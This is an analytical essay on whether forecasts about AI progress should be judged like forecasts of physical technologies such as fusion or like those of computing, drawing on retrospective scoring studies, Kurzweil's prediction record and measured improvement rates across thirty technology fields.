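# Forecast errors for physical and information technologies, and which kind AI resembles

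## The argument and its terms

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will do and by what date. Companies forecast to plan factories, and armies to choose which weapons to develop. Some forecasts have failed so often that they have become jokes. Fusion power, which would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei as the sun does, has seemed a few decades away for some seventy years. Flying cars never reached ordinary commuters. Molecular nanotechnology, which would use machines to assemble objects atom by atom, is still only an idea. Computers, by contrast, are known for getting faster and cheaper for longer than most people thought possible.

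Some writers argue that forecasters expect too much of machines that handle matter and too little of machines that handle information. Because artificial intelligence (AI) handles information, they conclude that someone who distrusts fusion forecasts should not distrust AI forecasts for the same reason. The argument matters most for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. Many people in the AI industry expect AGI soon.

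### Bits and atoms

*Physical technology* means technology whose purpose is to move, make, heat or power material things, such as aircraft, reactors and batteries. *Information technology* means technology whose purpose is to store, send or process information, such as chips, networks and software. The definitions rely on purpose because computers are physical objects too. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) made much the same distinction when they checked 1990s forecasts of warfare in 2020, comparing systems that gather and process information with systems that aim at physical effects.

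Some technologies are both physical and informational. Sequencing a genome takes wet chemistry, but the product is data, and the work sped up the way computing does. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil recalled that the Human Genome Project had sequenced only 1% of the genome halfway through its planned fifteen years. The data doubled every year, and because seven doublings take 1% past 100%, the project finished two years early. A driverless car is harder to classify, because its software has to interpret the road and a heavy machine has to stop in time.

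By 2000, engineers had a shorthand for the division, bits versus atoms. Robert Lucky used it as the title of a speech that year to the National Academy of Engineering, *Bits Versus Atoms*, in which he described serving on a committee that ranked the greatest engineering achievements of the twentieth century. Electrification came first, followed by the car and the aeroplane. The Internet came thirteenth, and CNN telephoned to ask why it ranked so low. Lucky observed that everything else on the list was a big physical thing that had taken a century to develop, whereas the Internet was only a set of rules. Trains obey physics and had changed little in a hundred years, but Lucky did not know what laws information technology obeys, and wondered whether it might expand without end. He also told his audience that creating information takes no energy, which is false for any working computer.

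Lucky, however, had what he called a secret thesis that physical and information technologies, like all technology, improve exponentially. He thought people noticed this first in chips because chips have a number to track.

The investor Peter Thiel gave the best-known version of the contrast between physical and information technologies. In a 2015 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company* (Conversations with Tyler), he placed stagnation "in the world of atoms, not bits". He said computers and the Internet had advanced much more than supersonic travel, space travel, energy and medicine. He was describing the pace of invention and made no claim about forecasts, and the first cause he gave was regulation, ahead of physics. When Cowen suggested AI as a way out of the stagnation, Thiel said it felt "slightly overhyped".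 In another interview, *Hope in the Valley* (Comment), he said that progress since about 1970 had come mostly in computing, and that the meaning of the word "technology" had narrowed as a result.

In *Technological stagnation* (The Roots of Progress), Jason Crawford objects that any one technology starts slowly, expands fast and then levels off. Electric power grew fast in the early 1900s and later matured, and nobody concluded that electricity was inherently a slow-growing technology. Information technology may be "just the current frontier", in which case computing's good record reflects its stage of growth, and computing will level off too. Crawford thought in 2021, fifty years after the first microprocessor, that it was due to do so, but AI has at least postponed that.

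### The argument and the reply

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The technologies that became bywords for hype were mostly physical: fusion power, flying cars, nanotechnology.
2. They met limits of materials, energy and safety that enthusiasm and money could not quickly shift.
3. Computing escaped those limits for decades and beat expectations.
4. AI runs on computing.
5. The record of overhype therefore says little against forecasts of fast AI progress.

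Much of the case for computing comes from Kurzweil (2001). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* argues that most long-range forecasts fall far short because people assume the present pace of progress will continue, when technology improves exponentially. Part of Kurzweil's evidence was *Moore's law*, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He also plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Their speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Lucky had also noticed that people had been publishing papers for twenty years to show that Moore's law must stop, and that all of them had been wrong.

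Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology, with less success. A Nobel laureate had put self-replicating nanomachines a hundred years away. Kurzweil accepted that estimate at the current pace of progress, but he believed the pace doubles every decade, so he cut the wait to 25 calendar years. That period ended in 2026 without such machines. Defenders of the argument can cite this as support, since exponential growth did not carry over from chips to nanotechnology. Kurzweil was also applying computing's record to a different technology, which is what critics accuse AI forecasters of doing.

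AI's own history is a problem for the claim that the famous overhyped technologies were physical. Gelman (2018) quoted a list, by a writer named Palko, of big goals that proved far harder than people had expected around 1970. The list includes fusion reactors, but also artificial intelligence, which is not a physical technology. A defender of the claim can answer that AI researchers then lacked the computing power their ideas needed, and that Moore's law has since supplied it. This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on computing power having been what was missing, which needs its own evidence.

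The comparison with fusion can also support the opposite conclusion, that AGI will take longer. The online post *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* expects fusion to come first because scientists know its physical laws, agree on a blueprint and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. For AGI, according to the post, they agree on neither the rules nor the blueprint, and the largest projects cost tens of millions. Spending on AI is now many times those figures, so that part of the comparison is obsolete. The part about understanding has held up better, though engineers have often built things that worked before anyone could explain them.

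Critics can accept all of the argument's claims about computing and still reject its conclusion, because computing depends on physical hardware. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers makes this objection in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). A chip has to fetch data as well as calculate, and fetching gets slower with distance, so memory soon limits the gains from better calculation. He judged that the performance per dollar of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from one-off tricks. In December 2025 he predicted that training ever larger models would keep producing gains for only one or two more years. AI capabilities did not plateau in the first of those years, and the second is not over.

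*Compute* is the amount of calculation available to train or run AI models. Increasing it requires more chip factories and more power stations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagined 100-gigawatt computing clusters and robot factories that copy themselves across the Nevada desert. *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, in Nautilus, replied that a country cannot multiply one high-end product without multiplying every component that goes into it, along with the mining, transport and permits. Dettmers argued that an AI that could do everything people do would have to do physical work, which he called the largest part of the economy, and that robots learn slowly because data from the physical world costs so much to collect.

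Tanner Greer argued on his blog The Scholar's Stage in 2022 that information technologies only coordinate existing ways of making things, and that a real boom would need new materials, new ways to move goods or new sources of energy. On that view, AI could exceed every forecast and still leave the economy much as it was.

The reply also has a gap, because it leaves out *algorithmic progress*, which means getting the same AI performance from less compute through better methods. A method that needs a tenth of the compute helps its user as much as a chip at a tenth of the price, and nobody has to build a factory for it. The reply also overlooks that much paid work is done at a desk.

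The two sides disagree about the *binding constraint*, the one limit that, if relaxed, would let a technology advance. When a finished drug is waiting for approval, better chemistry will not bring it to patients sooner. For AI, the candidates include chips, electricity, ideas, data and permission. The binding constraint may differ between *capability*, what a system can do in tests, and *adoption*, how widely and usefully people put it to work. For example, a shortage of robots may well stop AI from building houses, but it would not stop a model from proving theorems.

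Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, quantified the reply. They set a high bar for transformative AGI, requiring it to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They then listed ten conditions, estimated the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiplied. They gave cheap, capable robots a 60% chance and a massive expansion of chip and power production 46%. They gave running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker only 16%, partly because they expected hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in fifteen years. The product of all ten is 0.4%.

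If those three conditions were certain, the product would rise to about 9%. Physical limits therefore account for most of the pessimism but not all of it, and the 16% also reflects doubt about how much computation human-level AI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give low odds, but they argued that each estimate already assumes a world on course for such AI, in which people build factories far faster than they do today.

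### Scoring a forecast

Whether forecasts of computing "beat expectations" depends on what one counts. One common rule, which Kott and Perconti describe, counts a forecast as a success if the event happens within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year. Suppose a panel in 2000 forecast that a robot able to cook dinner would go on sale in 2020. The span is twenty years and the margin is six, so the forecast is a success if the robot goes on sale at any time from 2014 to 2026. It is a failure if the robot goes on sale in 2012 or 2030.

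*Forecast accuracy* is the share of forecasts that came true within a set margin, so it doesn't distinguish between those two failures. The *direction of forecast error* does. If the robot came in 2030, or never, the forecast was too early. If it came in 2012, the forecast was too late. "Early" and "late" describe the forecast, not the robot. A set of forecasts can have high accuracy even if every miss is in the same direction, or low accuracy even if its early and late misses cancel out.

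The argument about AI depends on whether technologies arrived earlier or later than forecast, but many studies measure only whether forecasts came true. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast for 2020 as true if the technology existed "in 2020 or earlier", so a forecast of a cooking robot would have counted as true even if the robot had existed in 2005. They found that forecasts about information technology came true more often, but their scoring cannot show that those forecasts were too cautious.

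Errors of caution also leave less of a trace, because a technology that nobody predicted has no forecast to score. Dan Wang's *Technological predictions* is a picture-book tour of forecasts from 1903 to 1970, which Wang calls unsystematic. In it, most predictions from before 1950 came true and most later ones did not, except in communications. Wang adds that people did not foresee mobile phones, the Internet or modern software, so the record probably understates how far computing exceeded expectations. The success of the earlier predictions also suggests that physical technology has not always fallen short of forecasts.

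The *improvement rate*, which does not depend on forecasters, is the yearly percentage by which a technology's performance, or its performance per dollar, rises over the long run. A doubling every two years is about 41% a year. Even a steady rate may change in the future. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how, early in the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to calculate that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

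### Which past cases to compare with

A *reference class* is the group of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge how a new case is likely to turn out. Muehlhauser (2016) studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, to examine the common view that today's projections deserve a discount because enthusiasts have repeatedly overhyped AI. That view takes AI's own past as the reference class. A forecaster who groups AI with fusion and flying cars will discount at least as heavily, while one who groups it with computing will discount little and may suspect that the forecasts are too cautious.

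The direction of a forecast's error may depend on who made the forecast rather than on the kind of technology. *Futurism's Track Record* reports the impression, from past predictions, that futurists tended to be right about what was feasible but too optimistic about when, while educated common opinion badly underestimated what would become possible. People usually judge fusion against its enthusiasts' promises but computing against everyone else's doubts, which could explain part of the contrast between the two.

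Whether AI is classed with physical or information technologies matters for claims of AI danger because most such claims include a date, which makes them urgent. Fisher and Severini point out that the question of whether AI will transform society comes before the question of whether it will help or harm, and that people answer the first question largely from their reading of the history of technology. That reading affects what people do, since those who believe that AGI is near feel pressure to build it first.

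Slower AI progress does not necessarily mean less danger. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, but they agree that AGI is a potential threat to humanity's existence and worth worrying about today. They distinguish two routes to catastrophe. In one, AI takes over ordinary work in bulk, which requires huge numbers of cheap robots and chips, so physical limits would delay it. In the other, a superhuman system does something terrible once, such as designing a lethal virus, so the hourly cost of running it would hardly matter.

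## Old forecasts scored against what happened

A large batch of old forecasts, including the forgotten ones, is better evidence about forecasting in general than the forecasts of fusion power and flying cars, which people remember because they failed. Since the 1970s, researchers have checked such batches against what happened, and several of these studies compared one field of technology with another.

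### Which forecasts came true

The most famous set of old forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which lists one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges from industry and universities rate each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 was the top mark and 2 meant a good prediction that had come true. About 45 of the hundred averaged 2 or better, which Albright counted as right.

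Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those for computers and communication were right, and no other field, including transport, aerospace, health and materials, got above 50%. According to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the judges gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and a wide range of uses for lasers. They gave their worst to nuclear explosives for mining, cheap defences against ballistic missiles, and human hibernation, for which Kahn and Wiener had made two forecasts, one for hibernation lasting hours or days and one for months or years.

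The judges differed greatly over how many of the forecasts had come true, but their combined result was close to an outsider's. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, judged that 49% of the same hundred forecasts had clearly come true by 2000. He thought another 25% were close, and counting those would raise the total to 74%. He had earlier put his own and his colleagues' forecasts at about 67% accurate.

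A score of 80% also means little without knowing how hard the forecasts were. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser complained that old forecasting exercises hardly ever allow a comparison with what educated people would have guessed at the time. Large companies already used computers in 1967, so pervasive business use was a much smaller advance than hibernation. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected at least ninety of the innovations to arrive. If so, they were far too optimistic overall, and least so about computers.

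Kott and Perconti compared physical and information technologies more directly. They took 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from 1990s works, including a novel, a magazine article and a book by a defence analyst. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts within their own expertise from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast scored 1 if any technologically developed country had a tested system, or had one on sale or in use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76, but scores varied a good deal by category.

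| Category of forecast | Kind of technology | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | Information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Information | 0.94 |
| Command and control | Information | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | Physical | 0.75 |
| Protection | Physical | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | Physical | 0.66 |
| Weapons against targets in sight | Physical | 0.50 |

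The 38 information forecasts averaged 0.87 and the 43 physical ones 0.65. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Kott and Perconti converted each score to a hit or a miss. If a score of 0.5 or higher counts as a hit, 36 of the 38 information forecasts were hits, against 30 of the 43 physical ones. If the two kinds were equally predictable, chance would produce a gap that large only about four times in a thousand (P = 0.0044). If only scores above 0.5 count, the hits fall to 32 and 27 and the P-value rises to 0.035, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

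These P-values somewhat overstate the evidence for a difference, because Kott and Perconti drew the line between the two groups after noticing the pattern in the categories. However, Albright had already found a difference in the same direction, so they were not simply hunting for one. Some of the physical forecasts also contradict each other. In the lowest-scoring category, one forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected no such guns on aircraft or on the ground. Another pair of forecasts conflicted over lasers, so the category could not have received a perfect score. Dropping one failed forecast from each pair would raise the physical hit rate only from 70% to about 73%, which leaves most of the gap between the two groups.

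How the categories were grouped matters more. Weapons against targets out of sight scored best among the physical categories, and most of those forecasts were about self-guided munitions, such as guided mortar rounds. The hard part of such a weapon is the sensing and computing. Kott and Perconti could reasonably have put the category with the information technologies, which would have lowered both groups' averages.

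Older forecasts give less support to a clean division between physical and information technologies. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions that Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical experts did little better than anyone else. The textbook section *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* gives Wise's results for 18 fields. In the middle half of the fields, between 38% and 51% of forecasts were right. Forecasts about new materials did best, with 78% of 18 right, and forecasts about housing did worst, with 18% of 22 right.

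New materials and housing are both physical, yet their scores differ by sixty points. Each had about twenty forecasts, so a few changed marks would move the percentages a lot, but not enough to close that gap. One possible reason for it is that a single factory can start making a new plastic, whereas a new kind of house requires builders, buyers and inspectors to change their habits. Materials did not stay on top, and were among the fields with 50% or fewer right in Albright's study of forecasts made a generation or more later. Different people marked different forecasts in the two studies, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Crawford's view that fields take turns at the frontier.

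Wise's count also conflicts with Wang's impression that most magazine predictions from before 1950 came true. Wise's count is the better evidence, because Wang was reading a picture book whose editor had chosen the predictions.

The largest collections come from the Tauri Group, a consultancy that worked for the US Department of Defense and later became BryceTech. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic machines were more accurate than the rest, but said their data did not explain why. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), an expanded study in 2012 found the same pattern. In the 2012 study, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them.

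Robots count as physical technology because their purpose is to move things, so the group that did best includes both kinds. That group may also have done best because of how people made the forecasts. Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and computing has many numerical trends to extend. Albright similarly explained the 80% by saying that the trends were already visible in 1967.

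### Too early or too late

All these results concern accuracy, but the argument about AI also requires that information technologies arrived earlier than forecast. Neither Albright's scoring rule nor Kott and Perconti's could have shown this. A forecast for 2000 could earn full credit whether the innovation arrived in 1975 or 1999. Except for the few forecasts that something would *not* happen, the only date error either study could detect was a forecast that was too early.

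The 80% and the 0.87 therefore mean that forecasters of information technology were too early less often than forecasters of physical technology. Their scores would be the same whether their forecasts were right to the year or ten years too late. The studies support the claim that people expected physical technologies too soon, but they do not show whether people expected information technologies too late.

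Fye and colleagues used the rule with a 30% margin on both sides, so a forecast that was far too late also failed. Computing forecasts still did better than most, which is evidence against the idea that they were habitually far too late. It doesn't rule the idea out, because success rates were low overall (about 38% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones), and even a field that did better than most could have had many late forecasts.

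The *signed timing error* is the year something happened minus the year forecast for it, so it is negative when the forecast date was too late and positive when it was too early. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, gives the example of a technology forecast for 1990 that appeared in 1987, an error of −3 years. Had it appeared in 1995, the error would have been +5. Errors of +10 and −10 cancel out, so a batch of bad forecasts can average zero. Mullins also reported the size of the errors without their signs.

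Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins, an engineer at BryceTech, to check forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. The main analysis covered 423 forecasts from 16 documents, about population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) came true on time. For most forecasting methods, the average miss was between five and seven years, but early and late misses largely cancelled out, so the average signed error was within a year and a half of zero. Mullins concluded that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. Fye and colleagues found the same for technology forecasts.

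That balance covers all technologies together, so it doesn't rule out opposite errors for physical and information technologies. If computers came sooner than forecast and reactors later, the two errors would cancel in the average. Mullins treated technology as a single field and divided the signed errors by forecasting method, so these figures cannot show whether computers tended to arrive sooner than forecast.

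The average also leaves out the worst failures, because an event that never happens has no date. Mullins had a signed error for only 236 forecasts. A forecast of commercial fusion power by 2000 would count as a failure in the success rate but would not appear in the timing figures. If the missing events had dates, the average would shift towards forecasts being too early.

The analysis included 58 expert forecasts, nearly all from a 1964 study by the research organisation RAND. Nineteen of the events had happened, on average about six years sooner than the experts forecast, and 39 had not. The experts were too cautious, on average, about the events that happened but apparently too optimistic about many of the others, so scoring only the events that happened would make them look pessimistic overall.

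Whether a forecast has come true can depend on its wording. Mullins counts a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as having come true, because engineers had built some, but not a forecast that they would be commonplace. One of the 1964 forecasts was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser pointed out that wide access might mean thousands, millions or billions of users, and that the forecast comes true in a different decade on each reading. If it means billions, the forecast was too early, although the Internet is the usual example of a technology that exceeded expectations.

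Some information technology forecasts were also too early, however they are interpreted. Wang describes a 1938 magazine prediction that a machine at home would receive the newspaper by radio every morning. Its author thought that only "certain technical details" remained to be perfected. Another, from 1940, predicted video calls. Both technologies took more than half a century to become part of ordinary life, and fusion has been forecast to be a few decades away for about as long.

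### Technologies that nobody forecast

All these studies start from published forecasts, so they leave out technologies that nobody foresaw. The most ambitious communications device in Wang's collection is a "television phone" rather than a mobile phone. The communications forecasts could therefore score well even though they missed the most important development.

Kott and Perconti regard a failure to foresee a technology as just as serious as a false prediction, because an enemy may have a weapon that nobody prepared for. They left counting such failures to later research.

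The omission is unfair to computing only if computing has produced more surprises than physical technology. Mobile phones and the Internet suggest that it has, but a fair count would also include surprises in chemistry, medicine and materials, which people notice less than consumer devices. It would also need a rule for what counts as one technology, since listing email, the web and online video separately produces more surprises than listing only the Internet.

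Forecasts that something will *not* happen are a partial remedy, because they fail when people are too cautious. Wise compared predictions Americans made between 1890 and 1940 that things would stay the same with their predictions of change, and found neither kind significantly more accurate.

Kott and Perconti describe a study in which participants in 1981 considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions had turned out right. This design can catch both developments that were wrongly expected and developments that were wrongly ruled out, but only among the possibilities somebody thought to list.

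### Scoring Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil's forecasts are mostly about information technology, and he rates their accuracy highly. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in the late 1990s. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that his admirers quote.

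The software engineer Dan Luu scored Kurzweil's predictions at 7%, but he marked a different list from the one behind the 86% figure. He used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions as it stood when an article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis cited it and repeated the 86%. The gap therefore reflects a different selection of predictions as well as stricter marking.

*Assessing Kurzweil* gives a more independent check of the 2009 predictions. Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong marked them and found slightly under a third true, about a third false and the rest somewhere in between. This is probably the fairest of the three estimates, though some volunteers may not have known the latest products. The share found true is far below what Kurzweil claimed, but it is respectable for specific predictions made a decade ahead.

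Even the number of predictions depends on how one divides a paragraph into separate predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces another of Kurzweil's own tallies from the same book, with 108 predictions instead of 147, of which he judged 102, or 94%, entirely or essentially correct. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first prediction false and the second true, so together they scored 50% although the forecast of intelligent roads had failed.

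The scores also depended on how a marker read a prediction's wording and when they checked it. Kurzweil had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard. He counted this as correct by including music players, cameras and phones, but one LessWrong commenter took "portable computers" to mean laptops, all of which had keyboards. Kurzweil had also predicted telephones that translate speech. By his own account, none was on sale in June 2009, but by December translation programs were among the most popular phone applications, so a marker checking that summer would have scored the prediction as wrong.

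Whichever tally is used, most of Kurzweil's misses were predictions that came true later than he said or have not yet come true. Luu blames his habit of assuming exponential growth in almost every area he could think of. Most of this large set of forecasts concerned computers and their uses, so the errors show that a forecaster who trusts computing's record can still expect too much too soon. They do not show that people in general expected too much of computing, since Kurzweil was among the most enthusiastic forecasters alive.

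Around 2020, a LessWrong commenter looked back at Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 and thought he had expected too much change in hardware and biology, including computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, but had done much better on software. Good speech recognition and glasses that display live captions had arrived, though only in the last few years before the deadline. In this one reader's impression, which isn't based on a count, the worst errors were about physical technologies.

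Kurzweil's larger claim is that measures such as computing power per dollar grow exponentially in every information technology, and that once a technology "becomes an information technology" it starts to improve in the same way. His reasons are that computing, storing or sending one more bit takes almost no material or energy, and that whenever one way of doing so reaches its limits, engineers have a strong incentive to find the next, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He does not expect this of other products. Razors went from one blade to two to four, but he mocked the idea that eight should follow, because shavers "are not (yet) an information technology".

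His main example is medicine. For most of history, he argued, doctors found treatments by accident, and progress was slow and steady. Once biologists could read the genome, they could treat it as software, designing treatments on computers and testing them on simulators that doubled in scale and precision every year. If that is right, the division between physical and information technology is little help in predicting long-run progress, because any physical field that goes digital will progress as fast as computing.

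In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years genetics and related sciences would push the gain above one year per year. A person's remaining life expectancy would then stop shrinking with age. Luu checked the starting figure and found a gain of about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from fewer people dying unusually young, which cannot continue indefinitely. The gain did not reach that level within ten years, and by 2016 Kurzweil expected it to do so by 2029.

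Genome sequencing, which produces data, did speed up enormously, as the Human Genome Project had shown. Living longer also depends on drugs, organs and patients, and progress there did not keep up. Medicine can therefore become an information technology in one part while its physical parts still limit how fast it advances.

The word "yet" weakens the claim. If a field that speeds up counts as having become an information technology, and one that doesn't is said not to have become one yet, then no evidence could count against Kurzweil. To be useful for forecasting, the claim needs a way to identify, before a field speeds up, whether it has become an information technology. Kurzweil thought in 2010 that medicine had already become one.

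## Measured rates of improvement in different technologies

Improvement rates are calculated from records of what machines could do and what they cost, so they do not depend on how anyone worded a forecast. They can also be used to test Kurzweil's claim, because a field that has become an information technology should improve at roughly the pace of chips.

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, describe how researchers find such a rate. They choose a measure of performance that reflects what the technology does and what its buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. They then collect values of that measure across as many years as they can and fit an exponential curve:

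Q(t) = Q₀ exp(kt)

Q₀ is performance in the starting year, t is the number of years since then, and k is the improvement rate. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, the curve becomes a straight line with slope k. Researchers usually write k as a percentage, so k = 0.43 becomes 43% a year. Growth compounds continuously in this formula, so a k of 43% produces a gain of 54% over twelve months. The difference is negligible for technologies that improve slowly. Moore's law corresponds to a k of about 0.35.

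### Thirty fields with long records

*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives improvement rates for thirty fields, most of which Benson and Magee had collected earlier. The table lists thirteen of these rates and how long a tenfold gain takes at each.

| Field | Kind of technology | Measure of performance | Rate per year | Years for a tenfold gain |
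|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical communication | Information | Data rate times distance, per dollar | 65.1% | 3.5 |
| Wireless communication | Information | Data rate | 50.4% | 4.6 |
| Chip memory | Information | Transistors per chip | 43.2% | 5.3 |
| LED lighting | Physical | Light per lamp | 36.2% | 6.4 |
| Electronic computation | Information | Calculations per second | 33.0% | 7.0 |
| Genome sequencing | Information | Base pairs read per dollar | 29.3% | 7.9 |
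| Passenger aircraft | Physical | Passengers times speed | 12.2% | 19 |
| Solar panels | Physical | Watts per dollar | 9.5% | 24 |
| Wind turbines | Physical | Watts per dollar | 9.2% | 25 |
| Batteries | Physical | Energy per kilogram | 7.0% | 33 |
| Combustion engines | Physical | Power per kilogram | 5.7% | 40 |
| Electric motors | Physical | Power per kilogram | 3.1% | 74 |
| Hybrid corn | Physical | Yield per acre | 1.2% | 192 |

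Twelve of the thirty fields are information technologies, if we count cameras and medical scanners, which produce images. Their median improvement rate is about 35% a year, compared with about 9% for the eighteen physical technologies. Most physical fields improve exponentially, as Lucky suspected, but at about a quarter of the speed.

The rates for physical and information technologies overlap. LEDs improved by 36% a year and industrial 3D printers by 38%, about as fast as processor chips. Electrical cables, measured by the cost of sending information, improved by 14.3% a year between 1858 and 1983. Power lines, measured by capacity, improved by 14.9% a year between 1889 and 1983.

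Some of the overlap comes from the choice of measure. The LED figure is light per lamp, so a larger lamp counts as progress. The 3D-printing measure multiplies printing speed by the size of the object and divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost, so small gains in all five compound into a large one. It also rests on only five data points. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared technologies by unit price, which ignores changes in performance. They noted that a transistor today may perform very differently from an early one.

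The rate of improvement in lighting depends heavily on what is measured. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, Vaclav Smil, who writes about the history of energy, calculated that the light indoor lamps produce per watt of electricity rose by only 2.6% a year between 1881 and 2014. That is less than a tenth of the LED rate. Smil included every kind of lamp, whereas the LED series follows one new kind from 1972. Efficiency also has a ceiling, because a lamp cannot emit more energy than it takes in.

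Smil's other rates are just as low. The efficiency of steam turbines in power stations rose by about 1.5% a year during the twentieth century, or 1.8% if the end point is plants that combine gas and steam turbines. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. The fuel economy of new American cars rose by 2.5% a year from 1973 to 2014. Corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950, within the range of 1.2% to 2.4% that Barry, Triulzi and Magee estimated in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) from patents and field tests. Smil concluded that most of the technologies modern life depends on improve by 1.5% to 3% a year, about a tenth of the pace of chips.

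The speed of intercontinental travel rose by 5.6% a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958, and has barely changed since. Triulzi and Magee's aircraft series fits an exponential curve almost perfectly, but it ends in 1975, so the fit doesn't show what happened in later decades. They also fitted their curves only to values that broke the previous record, so when a field stops setting records, its series ends and the stagnation doesn't appear in the data.

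### How the wrong rate misleads a forecaster

A tenfold gain takes ln(10)/k years. A forecaster in 2000 who expected batteries to improve as fast as memory chips, at k = 0.43, would have predicted ten times the energy per kilogram in a little over five years, or by about 2005. At the batteries' own rate of 0.07, the gain takes 33 years and arrives in 2033, 28 years later than forecast.

Now suppose a battery engineer in 2000 assumed that chips improve at the ordinary 7% a year. The engineer would expect chips with ten times the memory in 2033, but at the actual rate they would arrive in 2005, 28 years earlier. If the actual rate held until 2033, memory would improve more than a millionfold.

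Smil argues that success in electronics has led people to expect rapid progress in hypersonic aircraft, tailored cancer cures and 3D-printed hearts, a mistake he calls "Moore's curse". He does not count how many forecasters reasoned this way. The arithmetic shows that applying one kind of technology's rate of improvement to the other could make forecasts too optimistic for physical technologies and too pessimistic for information technologies, but it is not evidence that past forecasts went wrong for this reason.

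### Rates estimated from patents

Few fields have performance records long enough to measure their rate of improvement. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the thirty measured fields cover less than 15% of American patents, and hardly anyone has tracked performance in software or clinical medicine over long periods. The gap in software matters for AI, which depends on software as well as chips.

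Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to fill the gap by estimating rates from patents. Patents form a network because each cites earlier ones, and the four-step method assumes that a field improves faster when it builds on inventions at the centre of that network.

1. Group patents into fields by finding where American and international classifications overlap. Milling machines, for example, are the patents that belong to both US class 409 and international class B23C.
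2. Give each patent a centrality score, which reflects how many chains of citations pass through it. Compare the score with those in randomly rewired networks and with those of other patents from the same year, so that old patents do not score highly merely because of their age.
3. For each field, average the scores of the patents that its own patents cite.
4. Convert the average into an improvement rate, using an equation fitted to the thirty measured fields.

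The estimated improvement rates for the 1,757 fields ranged from 1.9% to 228.8% a year. MIT's later announcement of the work gave the range as 2% to 216%. More than 80% of the fields improved by less than 25% a year. In MIT's account, devices for removing hair and wrinkles improved slowest, and software for exchanging information across several channels improved fastest. Most of the fields that improved faster than chips were software. Fields with many patents were not much more likely to improve quickly.

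The patent estimates' ranking of technologies is more believable than the rates they give. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found that patent centrality accounts for 64% of the variation in rates among the 30 measured fields. The patent estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of them. The largest absolute error is for electronic computation, which improved at 33% a year but has a patent estimate of 102%.

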